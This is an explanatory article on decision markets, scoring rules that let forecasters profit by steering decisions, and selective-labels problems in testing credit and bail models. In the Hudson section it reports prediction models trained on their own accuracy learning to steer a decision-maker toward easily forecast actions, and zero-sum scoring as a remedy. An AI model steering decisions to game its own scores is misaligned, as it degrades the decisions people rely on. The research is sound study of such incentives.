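An asymmetric rule can work for a single expert. Suppose the company pays 2p − p² if the project succeeds and −p² if it fails, where p is the forecast for the project it chose. An honest expert expects to receive q², which rises with the true chance of success q. Project A is worth 0.25 to the expert and project B only 0.0625, so the expert wants the company to choose A. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) explain in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* that under such rules the company takes the action the expert thinks best and gets an honest forecast for it, but the forecasts for the other actions may be wrong. Othman and Sandholm call a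 rule with these properties quasi-strictly proper.

### Two borrowers and one loan

Companies that want forecasts from more than one expert can use a decision market, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. The company opens a separate prediction market for each option, chooses the option with the best price, and voids the trades in all the other markets. In the version theorists usually study, each trader who changes a price receives the score of the new price minus the score of the old one, so a trader earns money by improving on the previous forecast.

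Suppose a lender has money for one loan. The market puts borrower A's chance of repaying at 0.8 and borrower B's at 0.6. The last trader believes the chances are 0.9 for A and 0.89 for B. The lender pays traders by the logarithmic score.

| What the trader does | Final prices (A, B) | Who gets the loan | Trader's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects both prices | 0.90, 0.89 | A | 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.037 |
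| Corrects only B's price | 0.80, 0.89 | B | 0.89 ln(0.89/0.6) + 0.11 ln(0.11/0.4) = 0.209 |

The trader earns more than five times as much if the worse borrower gets the loan. The market was already nearly right about A, so correcting that price would earn little, but it badly underrated B. The trader only has to report honestly on B and keep quiet about A, and a lender would find it hard to tell that silence from having no opinion.

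The lender loses little in this case. If a repaid loan earns 1 and a default loses 1.5, as before, the lender's expected profit falls from 0.75 to 0.725. Suppose instead that the trader believes B's chance is only 0.75. To get B the loan, the trader must now push A's price below 0.75, despite believing that A's chance is higher. The trader still gains by doing this, because correcting B's price is worth 0.050 and correcting A's is worth only 0.037. The lender's expected profit falls by half, to 0.375.

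A single expert scored on accuracy prefers the most predictable option, while a market trader prefers the one whose price is furthest from the truth. A trader may therefore try to get an overpriced project chosen in order to profit from correcting its price. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a company is choosing between solar and wind energy, and the market puts the chance of making a profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If the trader reports this honestly, the company chooses wind, and the trader earns nothing because wind's price was already right. If the trader lowers solar's price to 1/3 but also falsely lowers wind's to zero, the company chooses solar, and the trader expects a quadratic score of 2/9 for correcting solar's price.

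The same payment can also lead a company to go ahead with a single bad project. Suppose a company will launch a product if the market price, read as the chance of success, is at least 0.6. The price is 0.8, but the last trader believes the chance is 0.5. Correcting the price to 0.5 would stop the launch and void the trade. If the trader lowers the price only to 0.6, the launch goes ahead, and the expected improvement in Brier loss is (0.8 − 0.5)² − (0.6 − 0.5)² = 0.08. The trader therefore has a reason to withhold the information that would have stopped the project. The Winkler rule avoids this because it uses the approval threshold as its baseline instead of the last price.

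### An experiment with void contracts

Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017), in *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, tested whether people take advantage of these incentives. They recruited workers from Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, and showed each one two urns of 100 balls. Each urn held either 32 or 68 black balls, and the participants knew which. An automated decision-maker was programmed to try to draw a black ball but had no information about the urns, so it ran a market on each. Each participant traded alone for eight rounds against a program that used the logarithmic rule.

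Teschner and colleagues made steering the decision attractive to traders. They set the opening prices so that in half of the rounds a trader could expect to earn more if the draw came from the worse urn, and they displayed the expected payout in each market. On average, steering returned about five times as much as honest trading. They also dropped nearly half of the candidates for failing a test on the rules. The main analysis covered 398 participants in four groups, which differed in how the decision-maker chose an urn.

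| How the decision-maker chose | Participants | Markets voided | Worse urn had the higher price | Decision-maker drew from the worse urn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drew from both urns | 67 | none | 17.4% | not applicable |
| Tossed a coin | 85 | one | 18.9% | 50.0% |
| Favoured the higher price, with some randomness | 134 | one | 21.5% | 40.2% |
| Always took the higher price | 112 | one | 21.8% | 21.8% |

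The coin-toss group separates the effect of void contracts from the effect of letting prices decide. In that group one market went void every round, but the traders couldn't influence which one, and their prices were about as accurate as those of the group with no void market. Prices became less accurate only when they affected the choice of urn, and only in rounds where traders could profit from steering that choice. In those rounds the two markets' errors added up to about 33 percentage points in the group with no void market, and to nearly 6 points more in each of the two groups where prices affected the choice. Void contracts therefore led to manipulation only when decisions were based on prices, and the effect was small.

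Decisions also got worse. In the rounds where steering the decision was profitable, the odds that the worse urn had the higher price were about 1.5 times as high in the two groups where prices affected the decision as where they did not. Over all rounds, this amounts to three or four more mistakes per hundred decisions, on top of the 17 per hundred that confusion and carelessness caused when nobody had any reason to mislead.

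Teschner and colleagues also conclude that randomness makes decisions worse, because the partly random rule led to 40.2 percent wrong draws and didn't reduce manipulation. This is a fair criticism of that rule, but they didn't test the remedy that theorists recommend, which also divides each score by the probability of the option chosen. Teschner and colleagues mention no such division when they describe the payments, and they write that participants under the partly random rule still had an incentive to manipulate.

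In a second experiment, they put 186 people into pairs who traded in the same markets, and compared the coin toss with the rule of always taking the higher price. They report that manipulation disappeared. The difference in pricing error in the rounds where steering the price was profitable was −0.6 points, but its standard error was 5 points, so the data are also compatible with an increase as large as the one in the first experiment. A rival who can undo a false price at any moment may well discourage people from setting one, but the experiment was too small to establish that. Fifteen minutes of trading for about $2.50 is also weak evidence of how a professional trader would behave, or a trained model with thousands of rounds to learn from.

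### Giving every option some chance

The incentive to steer disappears if the decision-maker gives every option some chance and pays more when an unlikely one comes up. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, start from any strictly proper scoring rule. If the decision-maker takes action a with probability d(a), the forecaster's score for that action is the ordinary score divided by d(a). Write E(a) for the ordinary score that the forecaster would expect if the decision-maker were certain to take a. The forecaster's expected score is then

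Σ d(a) × E(a)/d(a) = Σ E(a),

where the sum covers all the actions. The probability d(a) appears once as the chance that the forecast gets a score and once as the divisor, so it cancels. The forecaster expects the same total as if the decision-maker tried every option and scored every forecast, and gains nothing by changing the probabilities. Statisticians call this division inverse-probability weighting. Chen and colleagues compare it to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. If students know that one question is less likely to be marked, they neglect it, unless it carries correspondingly more weight.

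Suppose the lender with two borrowers gives the loan to the one with the higher price 95 percent of the time and to the other 5 percent of the time. It multiplies the score for the lower-priced borrower by 1/0.05 = 20. A trader who corrects both prices now expects a score of 0.037 + 0.209 = 0.246. One who corrects only B's price still expects 0.209, so leaving A's price uncorrected lowers the expected score by 0.037.

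Chen and colleagues show with a short argument that every option needs a positive probability of being chosen. If two experts disagree only about an action that the decision-maker will certainly not take, both expect the same score from any given report, so the same report is best for both. But their beliefs differ, so that report can't be honest for both. If there is only one expert, the decision-maker can sometimes rule out an action completely, but only after exceptional reports. Chen and colleagues prove that every such report has another arbitrarily close to it after which every action must have a positive probability, and they doubt that the exception is useful.

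The decision-maker therefore sometimes has to take an option it believes is worse. It can make the chance of this as small as it likes, but the payments grow in proportion as that chance shrinks. The table shows what the honest trader in the loan example receives if the lender picks B, the less likely borrower.

| Chance that the lender picks B | Multiplier | Score if B repays | Score if B defaults |
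|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.79 | −2.6 |
| 5% | 20 | 7.9 | −25.8 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 394 | −1,291 |

At 5 percent, the trader needs a deposit about a hundred times as large as the expected gain of 0.246, to cover a loss that happens about once in 180 loans. The lender has a similar problem, since it owes large sums when an unlikely option is chosen and a trader turns out to be right. Chen and colleagues show that the decision-maker's worst possible loss has no upper limit if the probability of some action can be arbitrarily close to zero.

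Later work has tried to make these markets easier to run. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance scheme that moves the market creator's risk to a third party. In *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021), people trade contracts instead of stating probabilities, and their expected payoff is the same as under the scoring rule. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) uses the divided scores to train simulated agents that each hold part of the information needed for a decision.

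The honesty guarantee applies only to forecasters who care about nothing beyond the payment for their current report. A trader who expects to return later may post a false price to mislead the others, then profit by correcting it. Ordinary prediction markets have this weakness too.

The lender also has to be willing to take the weaker option when the lottery selects it. Once it has paid for forecasts and learned that B is the worse borrower, it has every reason to ignore the lottery and lend to A. Chen and colleagues call the commitment "possibly noncredible", and Hudson adds that people often can't commit to a sufficiently bad action and may not know the exact probability with which they would take it. If traders doubt that the lender will follow the lottery, they again have an incentive to steer its decision. Suppose the lender announces a 5 percent chance of lending to the lower-priced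 borrower and multiplies by 20, but traders believe the true chance is only 1 percent. A trader who corrects both prices then expects about 0.08, and one who corrects only B's price expects about 0.22. Chen and colleagues point out that the incentives depend on what forecasters believe, so the lender needs a reputation for following its lotteries but doesn't need to publish a decision rule in advance. Following the lotteries also gives it data on options it would otherwise never have tried.

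### Paying for a recommendation with shares in the result

A company that only needs to know which project is best can ask an expert for a recommendation, follow it, and pay the expert a share of the profit. Suppose a lender gives a recommender 1 percent of its profit or loss on each decision. The recommender then shares the lender's incentive to lend to anyone whose chance of repaying is above 0.6, refuse anyone below it, and choose the better of two borrowers when there is money for only one. Every decision can be scored, because a refusal yields a profit of zero.

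In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer describe how the company can also learn how much the expert expects the recommended project to earn. The company sells the expert shares at rising prices. In a simple version, an expert who reports an expected value of m receives m shares for a total price of m²/2. The expert does best to keep buying until the price reaches the value they expect a share to have. An expert who thinks a share is worth 0.5 on average buys 0.5 shares and expects a profit of 0.125. If the recommended project made a share worth only 0.25 on average, the expected profit would be about 0.03, so the expert expects to earn less by recommending a worse project.

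Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the company can't give the expert a strict incentive to be honest about anything else in the forecast, such as the spread of possible profits or the probability of one particular outcome. In their example, the best project could end in any of four ways with equal probability, while a poor one is certain to end badly. Under a quadratic reward for forecasting the outcome, the expert expects to earn 1/4 by recommending the best project and 1 by recommending the poor one, and so recommends the poor one. Any extra reward for accuracy gives the expert some reason to recommend predictable projects.

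This payment works only if the company can measure what it wants. Profit is fairly easy to measure, but a hospital or a government would have to put all the consequences of a decision on a single scale. Hudson considers this a serious obstacle for advanced AI systems, because people's values are hard to specify and an outcome might change what the decision-maker wants or how honestly it can report. The company also learns nothing about projects the expert didn't recommend.

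Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that if the company consults several experts, it should also bar them from selling its shares short, because a short seller makes money if the project fails and so has a reason to promote a bad one. The ban removes one of the usual rewards for bringing bad news, since pessimists in ordinary markets profit from what they know by selling short.

### Forecasting something that is always observed

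The company can also score experts on a proxy for success that it will observe whichever project it chooses. For example, if it has already booked customer panels to try both of its possible products, it can ask its staff to forecast the panels' verdicts, score the forecasts when the panels report, and then launch the more promising product. The scores don't depend on which product it launches, so nobody can improve a score by influencing the decision, and the company doesn't need a lottery.

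Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, offer three ways to get a proxy:

- The decision-maker has some private evidence about one of the options, and the experts forecast what it is.
- An adviser who receives a share of the profit reveals a piece of evidence for the other experts to forecast. The adviser must not take part in the forecasting or collude with those who do.
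- Two experts each report a piece of evidence and earn a reward if they agree, with a penalty for agreeing blindly across many similar tasks. The other experts then forecast one of the reports. This fails if the two experts collude.

A proxy must be related to success, and a loose relation weakens the incentive to forecast honestly. In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations, the decision-maker's evidence is favourable with probability 2/3 if an option would succeed and 1/3 if it would fail. An expert who believes the chance of success is q should therefore forecast favourable evidence with probability 1/3 + q/3. Beliefs of 0.9 and 0.6 become forecasts of 0.63 and 0.53. Because the forecasts differ by only a third as much as the beliefs, the expected Brier penalty for misstating q by a given amount is a ninth of what it would be if success itself were scored. The company would have to pay nine times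 as much for the same incentive.

Experts also have no reason to reveal knowledge that is relevant to success but not to the proxy. For example, an engineer may know that the factory can't make enough of the new product. This doesn't help predict how a panel of customers will respond to a sample, so an engineer who wants a good score will leave it out.

In the simulations, three programs with different evidence learned to forecast the proxy, and a fourth learned to choose between two options using their forecasts. After about five million rounds, its choices were as good as those of an ideal statistician with access to all the evidence. Wang and Pfeiffer leave tests with people to future work. The fourth program picked its options partly at random while it was learning. Wang and Pfeiffer point out that a decision-maker who already knows how the proxy relates to success can choose without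 randomness. But a company that has to learn this relation from its own launches may never discover that the panels misjudge the kind of product it always abandons.

### Scoring two predictors against each other

With Hudson's remedy, predictors still forecast every option under ordinary scoring rules, and the decision-maker still takes the best option without randomizing, but there must be at least two predictors. Each one receives its own proper score for the chosen option minus the average score of the others, so the scores always add up to zero. A predictor gains no advantage by steering the decision-maker towards an option that is easy to forecast, because its rivals can forecast it just as easily.

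The main theorem combines this with an "optimistic" decision rule, under which the decision-maker believes the most favourable forecast for each option and chooses the option whose forecast is best. Under these conditions, in every equilibrium (a set of reports that no predictor can improve on alone), the decision-maker takes its most preferred option and all the predictors report honestly on it. Honest reports on the abandoned options do not lower a predictor's score, but they may not raise it.

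The two borrowers show how the proof works. Two predictors both know that A's chance of repaying is 0.9 and B's is 0.89.

1. If both report honestly, A gets the loan, and each has an expected score of 0.
2. If one of them lowers A to 0.8, the lender believes the other one and still lends to A. The predictor that lied expects to lose 0.037 under the logarithmic score.
3. If both lower A to 0.8, B gets the loan and the scores are again 0. But now either of them can return to 0.9, which gives A the loan and earns an expected 0.037. So the joint lie doesn't last.
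4. If one of them overstates B enough to win it the loan, the other can report honestly on B and beat it.

Hudson also proves that among symmetric rules only zero-sum scoring can achieve this result, so developers are unlikely to arrive at it by accident.

The theorem assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities. When they don't, steering can again raise a predictor's expected score. Suppose both predictors know that A's chance is 0.9, but only one knows that B's is 0.89, and its rival believes and reports 0.6. If the better-informed predictor is honest, the lender chooses A, and the predictor's expected lead over its rival is 0. If it reports 0.91 for B, the lender chooses B, and the predictor's expected lead is about 0.207. This is nearly the same gain as in the original market, because the predictor again gains most where someone else is most wrong. Two copies of one model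 may share nearly all their information, but two human experts are usually worth consulting because each knows things the other doesn't.

Hudson tested the idea in a small artificial environment with eight actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialised neural network supplied the true probabilities. The decision-maker chose at random but was more likely to pick the actions that looked best on the forecasts. Hudson deliberately let the prediction models take account of how their forecasts affected this choice during training, which makes steering much easier to learn than it would be from historical data alone.

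Models trained on their own accuracy learned to steer the decision-maker's choice. They became the most accurate about whichever action the decision-maker took, but their accuracy over all eight actions first rose and then fell sharply. The decision-maker's results stopped improving. Hudson explains that the worse a model's forecast for an action was, the more training pushed the model to prevent that action, and the less it pushed the model to correct the forecast if a correction would make the action more likely. With zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy and the decision-maker's results kept improving. Hudson also took models that had already learned to steer and trained them against slightly different versions of themselves, which reduced the steering faster and further than removing the incentive for it.

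These experiments include void forecasts, because each decision leaves seven of the eight actions untried, and a model can keep a bad forecast from being scored by steering the decision-maker away from the action it covers. But the decision-maker always takes some action and observes its outcome, so a model can only influence which forecast is scored. The experiments therefore test whether zero-sum scoring stops a model from steering the decision-maker between options. They don't test cases where a model could prevent any outcome from being recorded, such as a lender that can refuse everyone or a company that can abandon all its projects.

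## Denied loans and detained defendants: testing a predictor on approved cases

A lender that tests a credit model on its own repayment records has selective labels, because it observes repayment only on the loans it approved. A court has the same problem when it tests a risk model on the defendants its judges released. Such a test can make a bad model look better than a good one, even if every forecaster is honest.

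### Why accuracy on approved cases misleads

The borrowers' repayments are not a fair test of the predictor, because the lender chose people who looked safe instead of choosing at random. It may also have used information that never reached the database. *Learning under Selective Labels with Data from Heterogeneous Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) gives the example of a bail judge who notices how a defendant behaves, or whether the defendant's family has come to court.

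Suppose 100 loan applicants have identical files. A loan officer interviews them and finds that 50 are well organised and 50 are not. Each organised applicant has a 0.8 chance of repaying and each of the others has a 0.2 chance, so the average is 0.5. The officer lends only to the organised ones. The lender then compares two models that use only the files.

| Forecast for every applicant | Expected Brier loss on the 50 approved | Expected Brier loss on all 100 |
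|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.34 |

The forecast of 0.8 scores better on the lender's records, although 0.5 is the right forecast for someone who knows only the file. If the lender then replaced the officer with the model that predicts 0.8, it would approve all 100 applicants and half of them would default. With the payoffs used earlier, where a repaid loan earns 1 and a default loses 1.5, the lender would lose 25.

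A model trained on approved cases has the same fault. As De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) explain in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, it estimates the chance of an outcome among people a human has already selected, but its users apply that estimate to everyone. Medical statisticians have long studied a closely related problem called verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces it to diagnostic studies that confirmed the disease only in patients doctors chose to test.

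Suppose instead that the lender decides by a fixed formula and uses nothing outside the file. Approved applicants with a given file are then typical of everyone with that file, and statisticians call the outcomes "missing at random". (They are "missing not at random" if approval also depends on unrecorded facts related to repayment.) This helps only where the lender approved somebody with a similar file. A lender with a strict threshold has made no loans below it, and inverse-probability weighting can't help because the probability of approval there is zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that this is common under selective labels. In New Hampshire, a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so a model trained on released defendants can only extrapolate to such people.

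### Refusal as a form of censoring

Statisticians call an outcome censored when they can observe only part of it. Suppose a borrower has made ten monthly payments on a two-year loan when an analyst collects the data. The analyst knows that the borrower didn't default in the first ten months, but not whether they will default later. The borrower can therefore count towards the estimated default rate for each of those ten months and drop out of the calculation afterwards.

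This works if the borrowers who drop out are as likely to default later as those who remain. A cut-off date set by the calendar usually meets that condition. Early repayment probably doesn't, because borrowers who repay early tend to be in good financial health, which leaves a riskier group than the one that started. Statisticians call censoring informative, or dependent, when it carries information about the outcome in this way. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) connects dependent censoring with selective labels in neurology, where treatment decisions determine which patients have an observed recovery outcome.

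A refused applicant is like a borrower censored in month zero. The lender has the applicant's file and the refusal, but no repayment data. The refusal is also evidence about whether they would have repaid, because the lender refused them for looking risky. The strength of that evidence depends on how well the lender judges risk, which is what the analyst wanted to find out.

### What the records alone can establish

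Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications and approves 700, and 630 of those borrowers repay. The lender sees a repayment rate of 90 percent. Any number of the 300 refused applicants might have repaid, so the rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 63 to 93 percent.

In general, if a lender approves a share d of applicants and a share r of those repay, the repayment rate for all applicants lies between dr and dr + (1 − d). The gap between these worst-case bounds equals the share of applicants refused. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't narrow the gap, so a lender with a million applicants and the same two percentages still has a gap of 30 points.

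Measures of accuracy are uncertain too. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) notes that selectively labelled data don't determine a model's average loss without further assumptions. Suppose a model has a mean Brier loss of 0.08 on 700 approved applicants and gave each of the 300 refused applicants a 0.2 chance of repaying. Each refused applicant adds a loss of 0.04 if they would have defaulted and 0.64 if they would have repaid, so the mean loss over all 1,000 is between 0.068 and 0.248. If the model had instead given them a 0.5 chance, each would add 0.25 either way, and the mean would be 0.131. Missing outcomes therefore make the mean loss more uncertain when the model's forecasts for those cases are more confident.

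An assumption can narrow the range. If the lender assumes that between 40 and 90 percent of the refused applicants would have repaid, the overall rate must be between 75 and 90 percent. The assumption alone makes this range half as wide as the original.

### Contraction: testing a model on the most lenient judge's cases

Judges differ in how many defendants they release, so a defendant whom one judge would have detained may have an observed outcome because another judge heard the case. Lakkaraju and colleagues use this in *The Selective Labels Problem* to compare a model with human judges without guessing what any detained defendant would have done. They call the method contraction. With invented numbers, it works as follows:

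1. Find the most lenient judge. Suppose this judge heard 1,000 cases and released 900 defendants.
2. Rank the 900 by the risk that the model predicts for each.
3. Remove the riskiest, as if the model had detained them, until the number left matches a stricter judge's release rate. For a judge who releases 70 percent, this means removing 200 and keeping 700.
4. Count how many of the 700 missed their hearings. If 56 did, the failure rate is 5.6 percent of the caseload.
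5. Compare this with the stricter judge's own record. If that judge also released 700 of 1,000 defendants and 84 of them missed their hearings, the failure rate is 8.4 percent.

The court knows what happened to all 700 people in step 4 because the lenient judge released them all. Any unrecorded details the judge noticed in court could affect only which 100 people are missing from the ranking.

The two judges must hear comparable cases, so the method suits courts that assign cases at random. If the lenient judge heard mostly minor offences, the 5.6 percent would reflect the offences and not the model. Released defendants must also behave the same whichever judge released them. Finally, a single judge may hear too few cases for a reliable comparison. With 1,000 cases each, a difference of 2.8 points is about two and a half times its standard error, but with 200 cases each it could easily be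 due to chance.

Contraction can't reveal anything about the 100 defendants whom the lenient judge detained. It leaves them in jail whatever the model predicts, so it tests the model in combination with that judge. Suppose the model alone would have released 20 of them and detained 20 others in their place, four of whom missed their hearings. Between 52 and 72 of the people it released would have failed to appear, still fewer than the stricter judge's 84. If it would have released 40 of them and detained 40 others, eight of whom missed their hearings, the range would be 48 to 88, and we couldn't tell whether the model or the stricter judge did better. The method also can't test a policy of releasing more than 90 percent of defendants, because no judge in the data did so.

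### The bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues

In 2018 Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues published a large study of bail decisions in New York City. They used an algorithm to predict which defendants would miss court or commit a crime if released. They then used the nearly random assignment of cases to judges to compare decisions based on those predictions with the judges' own.

Judges released 48.5 percent of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1 percent. Of those released, 56.3 percent failed to appear in court, and the police re-arrested 62.7 percent. The judges may have known something that the algorithm didn't, but that would be a poor defence of these releases. If they released the high-risk defendants who made the best impression, the ones they jailed would probably have done even worse.

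The comparison between strict and lenient judges follows the logic of contraction. If strict judges were good at predicting risk, the extra people they jail should be the riskiest of those whom lenient judges release. Kleinberg and colleagues found that strict judges instead drew their extra detainees from the whole range of predicted risk. If they had jailed people in order of predicted risk, the strict judges could have achieved the same reduction in crime while jailing only 48.2 percent as many people, or a 75.8 percent larger reduction at the same detention rate.

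The best-known figures come from a policy simulation, which suggests that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7 percent without changing the jailing rate, or cut the jailing rate by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime. These figures deserve less confidence than the comparison of judges because they need a stronger assumption. A policy that jails the same number of people but chooses them differently must release some whom the judges jailed. Nobody observed what those people would have done if released, so the simulation has to estimate it.

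A judge may also have aims that the prediction leaves out, such as preventing violent crime in particular or avoiding racial inequity. The simulated policy reduced every category of crime, including violent crime, and could do so while reducing racial disparities. These results answer the two most obvious objections, though a judge might have other aims.

### Using every decision-maker

Chen, Li and Mao object that contraction produces a single failure rate from data that usually support only a range. They argue that this figure is likely to be biased without strong restrictions on how judges use unrecorded information. They propose using the records of all the decision-makers to calculate worst-case bounds for each. For example, a lender could use the records of three loan officers who were randomly assigned applicants with similar files.

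| Officer | Applicants approved | Applicants who got a loan and repaid | Applicants who got a loan and defaulted | Possible repayment rate for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 63% | 7% | 63–93% |
| B | 85% | 71% | 14% | 71–86% |
| C | 60% | 42% | 18% | 42–82% |

Because the officers see the same kind of applicants, a single true rate must lie in all three ranges, which puts it between 71 and 82 percent. The lower limit comes from Officer B, who lends to so many people. Officer C chose borrowers badly, and 18 percent of C's applicants borrowed and defaulted. At least that share of all applicants would therefore default, which sets the upper limit.

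Chen, Li and Mao also derive a condition under which the data determine the repayment rate exactly. Officer B approves 15 more applicants per hundred than A and collects 8 more repayments, so about 53 percent of the extra loans get repaid. Under their condition, 53 percent would also be the repayment rate for all applicants with such files. The condition holds, for example, if whatever the officers know beyond the file changes every officer's chance of approving by the same amount. The applicants whom only B approves are then typical of the whole pool. Here they can't be, because 53 percent lies outside the range of 71 to 82 percent. This isn't surprising, since the applicants whom only a lenient officer approves are usually the doubtful ones. Chen, Li and Mao call the condition strong and say that it may often fail in practice.

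They tested both versions on 10,459 home loans with known outcomes. They invented ten loan officers, gave them hidden information related to repayment, and deleted the outcomes for the applicants these officers refused. Models trained with the new methods predicted repayment better than models trained only on the remaining outcomes, and the advantage grew as the officers relied more on the hidden information. The version based on bounds did better even when the condition for an exact answer held, perhaps because the exact version requires a ratio that is hard to estimate. The officers were simulated, though, and a real lender had approved all 10,459 loans, so even the "full" data had selective labels.

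### Treating agreement as an outcome

Differences among decision-makers don't help with people whom nobody would approve. For these cases, De-Arteaga and colleagues rely on agreement among the experts. They train a model to predict the human decision, which is possible because every case has a recorded decision. If the predicted chance of a decision that would reveal the outcome is below 5 percent, they assume that the experts are right and enter the experts' prediction as if it were the outcome. They then train the risk model on these entries and the real outcomes.

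De-Arteaga and colleagues tried this on data from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using only the first referral for each of 47,305 children. Call workers decide which referrals to investigate, and the data show whether an investigated child was placed outside the home within two years. The added entries did not change the model's measured accuracy, probably because few referrals were almost certain to be dismissed. The method helped a great deal in a second test with partly artificial data, but the researchers had constructed the outcomes in that test so that the confident dismissals were correct.

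For some decisions, it is plausible to assume that consistent experts are correct, and the method lets an analyst see where a model contradicts them. As a test of accuracy, the method has the same weakness as recording every refused applicant as a defaulter. A forecaster who predicts which cases the experts will unanimously reject gets a perfect score on those cases, and if the experts share a prejudice, the recorded "outcome" reflects it. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave the study of shared misconceptions to future work.

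### Guessing how refused applicants would have repaid

Lenders have their own name for filling in the missing outcomes, which is reject inference. They do it mainly to train new credit models, and there are several common methods:

- The simplest is to count every refused applicant as a defaulter.
- Hard cutoff augmentation trains a model on the accepted applicants, uses it to score the refused ones, and labels each as a good or bad risk depending on which side of a cutoff the score falls.
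- Parcelling sorts refused applicants into bands by score and assigns labels within each band according to an assumed default rate, which the lender can set higher than the rate among accepted applicants with the same scores.
- Reweighting adds no labels, but gives more influence to accepted applicants who resemble the refused ones.
- The Heckman model, named after the economist James Heckman, estimates approval and repayment together, so that it can allow for unrecorded factors that influence both.

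Economists have studied such corrections for decades, but *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models* (2024) points out that most were for continuous outcomes rather than yes-or-no outcomes such as default.

Each of these methods replaces missing outcomes with an assumption that can't be checked against the lender's ordinary records. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) write in *Fighting Sampling Bias* that most studies of reject inference tested their models on accepted applicants. Such tests leave out the rejected applicants, whose outcomes the methods try to guess.

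### What 1,967 random loans revealed

Kozodoi and colleagues could do better because an online lender, Monedo, had approved some applicants at random. An earlier paper from the same project, *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019), describes these customers as getting their loans "without scoring". The data cover 59,593 applications for small loans in Spain: 39,579 that Monedo accepted normally, 18,047 that it refused, and 1,967 that it approved at random. A loan counted as bad if the borrower fell behind for at least three months in a row.

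Thirty-nine percent of the normally accepted loans went bad, compared with 66 percent of the random loans. The standard error of the second figure is about 1 point, so the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

Accepted applications make up 69 percent of the non-random part of the file, and 61 percent of those borrowers repaid. Even if every refused applicant had defaulted, the default rate for the whole group would be at most 58 percent, which is below the random sample's 66 percent. The file therefore can't contain accepted and refused applicants in the same proportions as the population from which the random sample came. Kozodoi and colleagues give Monedo's historical acceptance rate as 20 to 40 percent, which fits much better. At those rates, default rates of 39 percent among accepted borrowers and 66 percent in the random sample would imply that between 73 and 84 percent of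 refused applicants would have defaulted. So Monedo's refusals were mostly right, but a sizeable minority of the people it turned away would have repaid.

The random loans also show how misleading a test on accepted applicants can be. Kozodoi and colleagues trained a credit model on some of the accepted loans, estimated its performance on the others, and compared the estimates with its real performance on the random loans. One of their measures is the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen bad loan as riskier than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The model's real AUC was 0.80, and the estimate from accepted loans typically missed it by 0.12, which is a large error on this scale. The estimated share of bad loans among applicants whom the model would accept was off by 3.6 percentage points. The error was far worse for a simulated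 lender that retrained its model on each new batch of accepted applicants. The estimate from accepted cases was that 1.4 percent of new loans would go bad, but the real figure was 21 percent.

Reject inference improved the models only a little. The last column of the table is an average over acceptance rates from 20 to 40 percent.

| How the lender handles refused applicants in training | AUC on random loans | Brier loss on random loans | Bad loans among those the model would accept |
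|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 0.798 | 0.182 | 23.9% |
| Counts them all as defaulters | 0.668 | 0.235 | 31.4% |
| Hard cutoff augmentation | 0.803 | 0.183 | 24.6% |
| Heckman model, best version | 0.803 | 0.183 | 23.8% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 0.180 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 0.184 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 0.176 | 22.1% |

Kozodoi and colleagues' own method, bias-aware self-learning, ignores the refused applicants who are most different from the accepted ones and those who are nearly identical to them. It labels the remaining applicants only when a simple model gives a confident prediction. The gain is statistically significant but modest, and the data come from one lender.

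They had more success in estimating how well an existing model would perform. Their procedure keeps the refused applicants in the test data and assigns each one a random outcome, using the default probability from an earlier credit model. It then averages the model's performance over many such draws. This cut the typical error in the AUC from 0.12 to 0.01 and the error in the share of bad loans from 3.6 points to 1.3. The earlier model's forecasts are surprisingly useful in place of outcomes, given that the lender never checked them on refused applicants. In simulations, the procedure still beat a test on accepted cases when Kozodoi and colleagues deliberately corrupted those forecasts. But if the earlier model is badly wrong about some group that it always refuses, the test will repeat the mistake, and another lender would need to make its own random loans to find out.

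Kozodoi and colleagues do not report how much the random loans cost Monedo. Elsewhere they assume an average loan of $375, interest of 17.33 percent, and a lender that recovers half of what a defaulter owes. Under those assumptions, a repaid loan earns $65 and a default loses $155. Since 66 percent of the random loans defaulted, the average loss would be about $80 per loan, or about $158,000 for the whole sample. This estimate is rough, because under the same assumptions Monedo would have lost money on its normally accepted loans too.

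Random approval is harder to arrange where a wrong approval can injure someone, and few courts would release defendants at random to check a risk model. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, observes that high stakes make careful testing of an AI system essential but also harder to carry out.

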